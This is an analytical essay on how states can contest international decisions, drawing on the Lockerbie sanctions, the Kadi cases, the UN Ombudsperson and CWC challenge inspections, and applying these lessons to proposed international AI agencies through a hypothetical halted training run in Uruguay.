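On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. In November 1991 Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya hand them over and pay compensation. Libya refused because its law forbade it to extradite its own citizens. It relied on the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft, under which a state that has a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors. Libya said it had sent the case to its prosecutors and that Britain would not share its evidence. The weakness of this position was that Libyan prosecutors would be investigating a bombing in which their own government was a suspect.

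Libya sued Britain and the United States on 3 March 1992 and asked for interim relief to stop them from forcing it to give up the two men. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Security Council ordered Libya to comply and told all states to impose sanctions, including a ban on flights, from 15 April. Both Britain and the United States voted for the resolution.

In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request for interim relief on 14 April, by eleven votes to five. The judges reasoned that UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions and that this duty prevails over their other treaties. They would not now protect any rights Libya had under the Montreal Convention before the Council's decision of 31 March. Britain and the United States, the defendants, also had votes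 on the Council, and they had helped to change the law that applied to their own case while the judges were considering it.

The International Court of Justice took almost six more years to decide whether it could hear the case. Britain argued that the real dispute was now between Libya and the Security Council. In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1998), the judges found by thirteen votes to three that they had jurisdiction, because Libya had sued before the Council made any binding decision and a later resolution could not take away jurisdiction the court already had. But they voted ten to six to leave the effect of the Council's resolutions for the full hearing.

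Two of the judges disagreed about whether the court could review the Council's decisions. Francisco Rezek thought the court could examine any UN body's decision when a case required it, and that its independence from politics made it the natural place to do so. Stephen Schwebel, the court's American president, replied that the Charter's drafters had not meant to give it this power. He accepted that the Council has to obey the law, but noted that in many legal systems a body can be bound by law even though courts cannot review its actions. He also feared that defiant states would use the court to frustrate the Council's efforts against terrorism.

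The court never settled the question or ruled on Libya's claims. In September 2003, eleven and a half years after Libya brought the cases, the three governments ended them "with prejudice", according to the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of 1971 Montreal Convention* (2003). Libya therefore cannot bring them again. By then it had accepted responsibility for the bombing, agreed to compensate the families and renounced terrorism, as Dawn reported.

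The Council lifted the sanctions the same month, after what *Lifting of UN sanctions against Libya* (2016) calls "several delays". France had held out for more money for the families of people killed on a French airliner over Niger in 1989. Sanctions without an end date continue until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that vote. Libya therefore had to satisfy France as well as the two countries it had sued.

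### African governments stop complying

Libya got more help from its neighbours than from the judges. In June 1998 the heads of government of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, decided to stop observing parts of the sanctions. Their decision, *The Crisis Between the Great Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (1998), immediately exempted religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies and the OAU's own business. They would ignore the sanctions altogether from September if Britain and the United States still refused a trial in a neutral country.

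In its decision, the OAU cited a Charter rule that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on it. This argument was weak because the rule covers only the Council's efforts to settle disputes peacefully, and the Council had imposed these sanctions under Chapter VII. The underlying complaint was fair, though, because Britain and the United States had voted on a dispute to which they were parties. The OAU also cited the Charter's preference for sending legal disputes to the International Court of Justice.

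Three African leaders flew directly to Libya that July, according to MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998). In August Britain and the United States accepted a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015), a post on a blog about the case, attributes this to the OAU's decision and similar decisions by bodies such as the Arab League. The timing fits, and a threat to ignore the sanctions entirely would have worried any government that relied on them. Many of the victims' families also wanted a trial, so the two governments may have been ready to agree to one anyway. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. In 2001 the judges convicted one of the men and acquitted the other.

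African governments were safer refusing to comply as a group than any of them would have been alone, because the Council could not easily punish some fifty states at once. But collective refusal gives nobody a hearing. It helps a state that has many friends, whether or not that state is in the right, and it works only against measures that other states have to enforce. If the Council had authorized an air strike, African governments' refusal to take part would have made little difference.

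### Kadi and the terrorist list

The Security Council also imposes sanctions on individuals. A committee of its fifteen members keeps a list of people and organizations linked to al-Qaida and, more recently, Islamic State. Every country must freeze a listed person's money and bar that person from entry. In the list's early years, the committee gave the people it listed no hearing and often no reasons.

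The UN Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had never seen the evidence against him and so could not defend himself or have a judge check it. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution. They accepted that the EU could not have warned Kadi before the freeze, since he might have moved his money. They also left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

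The EU then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, let Kadi reply and froze his assets again. He won a second time in July 2013, when the Court of Justice held that evidence had to support at least one of the reasons for a listing. The European Commission had only the summary and no evidence, because the governments with the intelligence had not shared it. The judges suggested that the authorities could show sensitive material to the court alone, and the court would decide whether the secrecy was justified. But the authorities could not rely on material that the judges had not seen.

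The second judgment came too late to help Kadi much, because the UN committee had already taken him off its list in October 2012, after eleven years. His first victory had mattered more because it left European governments caught between the Security Council, which required them to freeze a listed person's money, and their own courts, which would not let them do so without a fair procedure.

### How the Ombudsperson's recommendation takes effect

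In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021) traces the negotiations and concludes that governments were never going to agree to a court. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, and any one member could keep a name on the list. The Council reversed this in 2011.

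A request now goes through these steps:

1. A listed person or organization petitions the Ombudsperson, who has four months to collect information from governments, including the one that proposed the listing. The Ombudsperson can extend this by two months.
2. For about two more months, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, often in an interview, and takes down the answers.
3. The Ombudsperson reports to the committee and recommends keeping or removing the name. The test is whether there is enough information today to give a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.
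4. If the recommendation is to keep the name, it stays. If the recommendation is to remove it, the name comes off sixty days after the committee has finished considering the report, unless all fifteen members want to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council.

The Insurance Commission of The Bahamas publishes an explanation of the last step because insurers also have to enforce the list. A single committee member that agrees with the Ombudsperson can stop the other fourteen from overruling the recommendation. Those fourteen can still send the case to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. In the first ten years under this rule, nobody did so and the committee never overruled a recommendation.

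The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over intelligence. Some governments have agreed to share classified material, which the Ombudsperson may read but not pass on without their permission. The petitioner may therefore have to answer an accusation knowing only its outline and not who made it. A criminal court would require more than this. But the Ombudsperson can base an opinion only on information that governments provide, so a government that wants to keep someone on the list has good reason to provide it.

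By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). It granted 71 requests, denied 31, and removed 66 individuals and 28 organizations from its sanctions list. Removals have continued. In June 2025, for example, the committee delisted Hajjaj al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti, after considering the Ombudsperson's report, according to the notice reprinted in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

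A success rate of 70 percent shows that the committee had kept many people under sanctions whom it was willing to release once an outsider had looked at their files. It does not mean that most listings were mistakes, because people with hopeless cases may not apply, and someone who did help al-Qaida can get off the list by showing that he stopped long ago.

The office is less secure than its record suggests. The post was vacant for nearly a year after the second Ombudsperson left in August 2017. The third, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 and complained that the office lacked institutional independence. The current mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and the office would close if the Council did not renew it.

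### States and people on other lists

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson takes petitions only from individuals, groups and organizations on this one list. Most of the people and organizations under UN sanctions are on other lists, for reasons such as involvement in a civil war. *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) argues that the Council still denies due process to those on the other lists, and that this damages its legitimacy.

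These people can apply to a "focal point" in the UN secretariat, which had received 124 requests by March 2024 (United Nations (2024)). It used to do little more than pass requests on. A resolution the Council adopted later that year lets it talk to petitioners and gather information. The resolution also requires the sanctions committee to tell petitioners the reason for its decision (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures for People, Entities*). But the committee still decides by consensus, so any member can keep a name on the list.

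Governments have defended the difference by arguing that lists tied to a particular conflict are bargaining tools, and that the Council may need to time a removal to suit peace talks. That may be a reason to keep a militia leader on a list for a few more months, but it does not explain why someone the committee has mistaken for a militia leader should have no independent reviewer.

The permanent members also influence who runs the committees. Elected members agreed on committee chairs for 2026 and sent the list to the permanent five by October 2025. The five replied only in late December, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and the United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee.

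A state under sanctions has no Ombudsperson. The Council created the office because lawsuits like Kadi's were making its terrorist list hard to enforce, and sanctioned governments had not put the Council under similar pressure. If an outsider could review sanctions on a state, each permanent member would also lose some of its power to keep those sanctions in place. A government's best hope is usually to change the Council's mind. Syria did this in November 2025, when the Council voted to take the country's new president off the terrorist list (Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2025)).

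States have done slightly better against sanctions that the EU imposes on its own initiative. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela could challenge EU restrictions on selling it certain equipment, even though it was a foreign state and the restrictions applied directly only to European companies. Venezuela lost on the merits two years later, but it had a hearing before independent judges, which Libya never got on the UN Security Council's sanctions.

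### Inspections at twelve hours' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with urgency by limiting how long anyone has to object. A member that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a challenge inspection of any site in that country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

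Inspections therefore go ahead unless 31 members vote to stop them within half a day, which a large state would find hard to arrange. A small state can also demand an inspection of a large one, so the terms are unusually equal for a security treaty.

The accused state has more protection once the inspectors arrive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, they must reach the country as quickly as possible, and the state then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, it may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers or let the inspectors see only some rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room contains nothing banned. Afterwards, the Executive Council can consider whether the accuser abused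 the procedure and should pay for the inspection.

All this is untested, because no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW recorded a practice run in the United States in August 2001. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* calls the procedure the treaty's most significant feature. A government may hold back because it would have to reveal what it knows, or because inspectors who found nothing would appear to clear the accused. It can also start with a less dramatic step, such as asking the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation.

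On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. One target was a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had seen no banned activity the year before. The treaty's time limits would have allowed inspectors into that site within about a week of the chemical attack, but Syria might have obstructed them. Another OPCW team, sent to investigate the chemical attack, reached Damascus on the day of the air strikes but didn't get to Douma until a week later.

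The treaty's equal terms are also less equal in practice. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security interests. The treaty has no such exception, and passing a similar law would be much more dangerous for a small state.

### Does review weaken urgent action?

Schwebel's worry about defiant states is part of a broader argument against review. Judges take time, which a dangerous government or group can use. Judges may also demand evidence that a government can't disclose without losing its source. And a state that thinks it might win in court has less reason to comply.

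Delay is the least convincing objection to review. The sanctions on Libya began on the planned day despite its court case, and Kadi's money stayed frozen while he sued. A Chemical Weapons Convention inspection team can prepare during the 12 hours allowed for objections. The harm from waiting fell almost entirely on the person or state seeking review. But later review can lift a freeze and can't undo a bombing, so it is much less useful against force than against sanctions. The International Court of Justice also refused Libya interim relief, so we don't know how the Security Council would have reacted if the court had granted it.

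Secrecy is a more serious problem. In Kadi's second case, the EU could not defend the freeze because it lacked the necessary intelligence. If a government had withheld good evidence to protect an informant, the judges could have released the money of someone who was financing terrorism. Letting a judge or an Ombudsperson see the evidence in private reduces that risk, if the government holding it trusts them. The 31 refusals suggest that some governments have trusted the Ombudsperson enough to make their case. Inspectors of AI companies would face a similar problem with trade secrets.

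There is some evidence that review encourages defiance. When the OAU decided to stop complying with the sanctions, it welcomed the 1998 judgment on jurisdiction and wanted the Council to suspend the sanctions until the court had ruled. The judgment probably made breaking the sanctions look more respectable. But the compromise that followed led to the trial that Britain and the United States had failed to obtain in six years of sanctions.

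A lack of review can also weaken the Council, because it relies on countries' banks, airports and police to enforce its sanctions. In the case of the al-Qaida list, European courts were ready to annul asset freezes that no independent person had checked, and the Council gave up some control over the list partly to keep Europe enforcing it. Governments have nevertheless enforced many other UN sanctions that nobody can review.

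## What recourse do proposals for an international AI agency contain?

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for international AI bodies and lists five open questions about how to design such a body, such as whether members should decide by consensus or by simple majority. None of the five is about how a member could challenge a decision.

A few proposals include draft treaty text or a list of organs and their functions. Most are meant as illustrations, so it would be unfair to expect a finished appeals procedure. But some specify quorums, deadlines and vote shares, so their drafters probably considered what they left out less important.

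### A treaty against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. An online supplement to the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban superintelligence worldwide and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. The drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an example for experts to rework. They expect governments to split it into several treaties, and they call their numbers best guesses.

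The treaty's limits on training runs would bring a lot of ordinary research under the agency. It measures a training run, the process that creates or improves a model, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires states to report any run above 10^22 before it starts. MIRI's revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the lower limit in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* of that version, from May 2026, compares 16 such chips to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab. A country with hardly any AI industry could therefore end up in a dispute with the agency over a university project.

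The agency could also pause a run until it considered the run safe, order a state to switch off chips whose use it could not verify, and ban whole lines of research. A Conference of all members, with one vote each, would set general policy. A 15-member Executive Council would make most of the important decisions, and a Director-General would run the technical staff.

### An appeal against delay

Suppose a university in Uruguay wants to train a model that reads medical scans, and the run falls between the two limits. Uruguay reports the run to the agency. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. Uruguay may then "appeal excessive delays to the Director or the Executive Council". No other clause in the treaty expressly lets a state appeal against the agency.

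The Director-General is in charge of the staff who are taking too long, so the council is a better choice for an appeal. But the treaty sets no deadline for the council's answer and does not define an excessive delay. Uruguay has no appeal if the agency refuses the run or pauses it halfway, so an official who wanted to avoid an appeal would do better to refuse quickly than to delay.

Uruguay could also challenge a ban on some kind of research. States, organizations and individual researchers may ask the division that decides which research to ban to change what is banned. The division would be reviewing its own decision, but Uruguay, like every member, would have a representative in it.

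The treaty also has a general procedure for disputes. Any member may raise a concern about how another member is carrying out the treaty. The other member must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend military action.

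The opening words of this article might be broad enough to cover a complaint about the agency, but every later step is written for a complaint against another member. The treaty also doesn't provide for arbitration. The IAEA's model agreement does allow arbitration of disputes between a state and the IAEA, though it excludes the Board's most serious findings.

Scher and colleagues say they took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can also take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both sides agree. Their notes mention the court, but the dispute article in both versions leaves it out. They chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before attacking anyone. That is a good reason to let a council that can meet within a day decide first, but a court could still review the decision afterwards.

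### How many votes it takes

The council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the Conference elects to two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. A quorum would be ten members, or two-thirds of the council, and most decisions would need a majority.

If a majority means most of the council members at the meeting, six votes are enough when only ten attend. The five permanent members would then need just one elected member to approve an inspection or to find that a state had broken the treaty. If it means a majority of the whole council, they would need eight votes, including three from elected members. The draft doesn't specify which majority applies, except for changes to the training limits and similar technical rules, which need a majority of members "present and voting". Abstentions then do not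 count, so if ten members attend and four abstain, four votes can change the limit for every country.

The voting rules can also favour smaller states. The ten elected members could form a quorum and win any vote without the permanent five, even votes that need two-thirds. On the Security Council, a single veto would stop them. But all ten would have to agree, and half of their seats come up for election each year.

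Any six members could stop the council from meeting by staying away, because the other nine would not make a quorum. Their absence could leave a state's complaint unanswered, even if none of them opposed it.

Most states would rarely sit on the council. If 190 joined, 185 of them would share the ten elected seats, and each would serve two years in every 37 on average. Unlike the IAEA's model agreement, the treaty does not give Uruguay a right to speak when the council discusses its case. It also lacks a rule like the ICAO Council's that bars members from voting on their own disputes.

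The council's majority also controls inspections. MIRI's treaty requires a vote to start a challenge inspection, so Uruguay would need at least six votes to get inspectors into an American data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a vote stops it.

Once the council has approved an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. The inspectors need the state's approval, and the state need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can raise that limit by majority vote. The state has no procedure for objecting that a request is abusive.

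The Director-General can change the training limits without a vote if waiting would create a security risk. Such a change lasts 30 days. To keep it, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes. The treaty does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing the same change when it expires.

Amending the treaty itself is much harder. A third of the members must support considering an amendment, and it fails if even one member rejects it. Uruguay, for example, could block an amendment to the article on training but not a new training limit. Small states would thus have a veto over the parts of the treaty that will seldom change but very little influence over the numerical limits, which might change every few months.

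### Force first, review afterwards

The treaty lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member does not need the council's permission to act, but it must try other means first except in an emergency. It must use no more force than necessary, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once those conditions are met. Other members promise not to retaliate.

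The evidence may be easier to find than this suggests, because the treaty presumes that unauthorized AI development beyond its training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose the Director-General lowers the reporting limit overnight, while a Uruguayan university is halfway through a training run that had needed no approval. If the university continues, another member could argue that the presumption applies. Nobody is likely to bomb Uruguay over this, and the rule on necessary force should prevent it. But Uruguay would have had nowhere to contest the new limit, and the council would not yet have voted on it.

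The council reviews each attack afterwards and reports to the Conference. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same measures as for other violations, such as sanctions. The treaty does not mention compensation, though its list of measures is not exhaustive. The permanent members are among the states most able to carry out such an attack, and they would always have five of the votes on whether it was justified.

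Scher and colleagues defend putting all this in writing. They think governments that understood the danger would attack a superintelligence project whether or not a treaty allowed it. Stating the conditions openly should deter such projects, and it let the drafters add safeguards against abuse. This argument has some merit, because a state under attack could at least point to the attacker's published conditions for stopping. But the safeguards depend on a council in which the attacker may have a vote.

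Leaving the treaty would not help either. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Bolivia left the drug convention to get better terms, but a state that left this treaty would give up its chips and its vote and still face the threat of attack through Protective Actions. The drafters want exit to be hard because one state that left to race for superintelligence might prompt others to follow. That makes sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but it leaves members more dependent on recourse inside the treaty.

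### From fifteen members to two

The revised version of November 2025 cuts the council from fifteen members to two, the United States and China, with the option of adding others later. It drops the Conference and replaces the agency's staff with a technical body. The two governments must agree on every new decision, and each can veto anything the technical body does.

Uruguay would lose even its appeal against delay, and the agency's silence would no longer count as approval. A training run above the lower limit would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Uruguay could suggest amendments, but the American and Chinese governments could adopt their own without its consent.

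The consensus rule also protects the two governments themselves, since each could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that its own attack on another state was unjustified. A small state backed by Washington or Beijing would get some protection from the same rule, much as Iran does from Russian and Chinese vetoes in the Security Council, but a state without such backing would have none.

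Scher and colleagues write that this arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". The United States and China lead in AI, no agreement would work without them, and two governments can change the rules faster than a hundred. The plan leaves the choice of other council members to negotiations. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join the agreement, some because they see the danger or want access to AI infrastructure, and others perhaps because of sanctions. They admit that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course creates more.

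These are reasons for letting the United States and China run the agreement, but not for having them judge every complaint. A separate panel could hear Uruguay's case without slowing down changes to the limits. MIRI's summary describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. The council might be neutral in a dispute between Uruguay and Argentina, but not in one between Uruguay and the United States, because the United States would have to agree to any ruling against itself.

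### Losing good standing or a certificate

Other proposals rely on trade rather than military force. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its model is Intelsat, an organization through which governments shared the cost and control of communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, and other countries could buy in later.

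Votes would follow each country's share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, enough to decide most questions alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, and later investors could buy 23 percent. The last 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning they have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member.

A non-member in good standing could buy access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose these benefits and that promise, and members would cut it off from AI-related trade.

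Half of the reserved 10 percent would be split equally among countries. If there were 180 countries, each would get about 0.03 percent, the same as Nauru's share of the votes at the IMF. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so a country like Nauru would have no seat and no say in whether it was in good standing.

Deciding that question requires two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the other founders together hold 67 percent, just enough. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree, but the draft treaty text in the appendix omits this condition. Without it, the United States and a few large investors could reach two-thirds of the votes even if most of the founders objected.

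The draft treaty has no procedure for disputes or appeals, so a country that lost its good standing could not contest the decision. This would be one of the easier gaps to fill, because the main questions are factual. A tribunal could decide whether a country had trained a model above the limit without judging how dangerous the model was.

Forethought worried about abuse by the United States, so its proposal would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and would give each founder part of the encrypted models. A founder such as Germany would therefore have a way to stop an American takeover of the project, but countries outside the founding group would not.

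The proposal describes the group as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI. It also says that many of its details are certainly wrong. The treaty would be temporary, and a permanent one would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Other countries could ask for a right of appeal then, but the members would already have AGI.

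*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a government's oversight of AI met minimum standards. Other states could refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling it advanced chips. Poorer countries could ask the organization to monitor their companies for them, which should make certification cheaper.

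The organization might also require each member to enforce these trade bans as a condition of its own certificate. The proposed advantage is that states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas they normally have to act together to enforce them. But the requirement would isolate a country wrongly refused a certificate, since a friendly neighbour that kept trading with it could lose its own certificate.

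The recommendations protect weaker states through the make-up of the board, which would include countries with and without leading AI companies, as well as technical experts and civil society. The board's procedures should also stop governments from using the organization for political ends outside its mandate. The recommendations do not include a way to appeal the refusal of a certificate.

A country without a certificate might complain at the WTO about the import bans, but only against an importing government. That government could defend its ban as a safety measure and, if it lost, appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Even a binding win would end only that government's ban, and the organization could go on refusing the certificate.

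### An adjudicator that gives advice

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of these proposals with a separate body for disputes. The paper, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggests a broad treaty on AI with a more detailed protocol on safety. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. The least risky would need no international rules, the next would need a licence, the third could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build the fourth until it became safe enough.

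A council would make the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor members. An adjudicator would hear disputes between states, as well as cases from countries without adequate laws of their own, for example on who pays for harm from AI. The adjudicator could only send its findings to the council and recommend a remedy or penalty, and the council would decide what to do.

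Having the adjudicator hear the case is better than having the council hear it, because a public finding in Uruguay's favour would be awkward for the council to ignore. But the adjudicator's recommendation would have no effect until the council adopted it, unlike the Ombudsperson's recommendation to take a name off the al-Qaida list. The council could also reject it, as IFC's Board rejected CAO's findings.

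The adjudicator's listed functions do not include hearing complaints against the agency, but they do include "international law related to global AI risk and safety", which a sympathetic adjudicator could read as covering the agency's own conduct. A state could draw good arguments from the protocol's principles, which require restrictions to be proportionate to the risk and to do as little harm as possible to other goals, such as prosperity and privacy. Uruguay, for example, could argue that its medical model belonged in the licensing tier rather than in the joint laboratory.

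It might still lose, because Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend relying on the most cautious estimates of risk when scientists disagree. They describe their recommendations as preliminary and the institutions as possibilities that need more research. They cover the adjudicator in a few lines of a summary table, so they may not have decided whether it should hear complaints against the agency.

| Proposal | Who may complain | About whom | To whom | Possible result |
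|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A member | The agency, for delay | The Director-General or the council | Not specified |
| The same draft | A member | Another member | The council of 15 | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions or a call for force |
| Scher and colleagues | A member | Another member | The United States and China, which must agree | The same measures |
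| Forethought | No procedure | | | |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A member | Another member | An adjudicator, which advises the council | Whatever remedy the council accepts |
| Trager and colleagues | No appeal among the recommendations | | | A WTO case against an importing state might be possible |

### Where governments stood in December 2026

Governments' proposals were less developed than these drafts. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed subjects were human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. They did not include a state's right to challenge an international decision. Most small states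 have no seat of their own in the G20, although the African Union and the European Union represent their members there.

The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI are open to a wider range of countries. The panel's experts assess research on AI's capabilities and risks, and the dialogue lets governments discuss how to respond. Neither offers an appeal, but states have nothing to appeal yet because neither can order them to do anything.

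Finland's call and Singapore's proposed convention had not produced an agency either. Small states could therefore still ask for a right of appeal before negotiators settled an agency's powers. The founding treaty could include that right, as the Seabed Authority's treaty includes the right to sue it.

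## Could contestation work when an AI agency's decisions are secret, urgent and hard to reverse?

An AI agency might have to stop a training run within hours, on evidence it cannot show the state concerned. The agency and the following case are hypothetical, but many of the rules come from existing treaties and drafts.

Uruguay has one large computing centre, with 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A university is using them, with the agency's approval, to train its model for reading medical scans. The run should take 20 days, but on the twelfth day the agency orders Uruguay to halt it. A member of the agency's council has passed on secret intelligence, which the agency will not disclose.

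It is an intercepted message in which one of the centre's engineers tells a friend that the global model runs every night on the other machine. The agency suspects that two machines are together training a large general-purpose model, and that the medical project is a cover. But the engineer also works for the national weather service across town, and the global model forecasts the weather. The weather service's computer has 12 AI chips, too few for Uruguay to have to declare them. Uruguay could explain all this in a minute if it knew about the message.

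### A council that judges its own decisions

Suppose first that the agency follows MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives it a council of 15 states. In the first hour, the university saves a copy of the half-trained model and stops the run. Uruguay asks for the agency's reasons. The agency cannot give them, because intelligence services usually share information on condition that nobody passes it on without their permission. In its notes, MIRI suggests that the agency might adapt this practice, and points out that the practice can keep information even from oversight bodies.

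Within a day, inspectors search the centre. They count 256 chips and find no other machine. This ought to help Uruguay, but the government that supplied the message says the other machine must be somewhere else.

Uruguay complains to the council, which has no deadline to answer. The council must provide "appropriate information", but it decides for itself what is appropriate. In the third week, it votes to keep the halt in force. The government that supplied the message takes part in the vote, and Uruguay is not present.

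An emergency change to the training limits would lapse after a month unless the council approved it. In the revised version by Scher and colleagues, however, an order to halt a particular run lasts until the agency's technical body considers the run safe. By the sixth month, the university's grant has run out and two of its engineers have moved abroad.

This could have happened even if everyone on the council acted in good faith. Its members could not explain the message they had, and they had no duty to ask the only people who could. The revised version would put Uruguay at an even greater disadvantage, because the technical body would give all its information to the United States and China, while Uruguay would normally see sensitive material only if those two governments invited it to a meeting.

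### The same order before an independent panel

Suppose the treaty also creates a panel of three, a judge and two AI experts, none of whom works for the agency or for a government. The agency can still halt a run at once, but the halt lapses after seven days unless the panel confirms it. The International Seabed Authority has a similar rule for incidents that threaten serious harm to the sea. Its Secretary-General can take emergency measures, which last until the Council decides how to respond, or for 90 days at most. A 90-day limit would be too long for a training run that takes 20 days.

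Uruguay also picks a security-cleared lawyer from a standing list to read the intelligence on its behalf. An advisory centre helps it with everything else. The centre is like the one in Geneva for WTO disputes, but has engineers as well as lawyers.

- Hour 1: The university saves the model and stops the run.
- Hour 24: Inspectors search the centre. The agency has not yet told Uruguay what it suspects, because a guilty state could use the warning to move its chips.
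- Hour 48: The cleared lawyer reads the message and argues that Uruguay cannot answer an accusation it has not heard. The panel makes the agency tell Uruguay that it suspects a second computer. The message itself stays secret, since it would show whose mail someone is reading.
- Day 4: Uruguay sends a list of every computer in the country with more than a few AI chips, including the one at the weather service.
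- Day 6: Inspectors visit the weather service and find 12 chips and years of nightly forecasts. Uruguay could have forged the records, so the panel confirms the halt for up to 30 days while the agency checks them against the chip supplier's sales.
- Day 12: The sales records match. The panel lifts the halt, and the run continues from the saved copy.
- Month 3: The agency compensates the university.

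The panel considers only whether the agency had the power to give this order, whether credible evidence pointed to this particular run, whether Uruguay had a fair chance to answer, and whether a milder measure, such as posting inspectors at the centre, would have been enough. It cannot rule that the training limits are too strict. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar limit in NORI's case, where the judges could not replace the Seabed Authority's judgment but could check whether the company knew what it had to answer. The AI panel would also examine the evidence, because a fair procedure would be of little use to Uruguay if nobody could question what the message meant.

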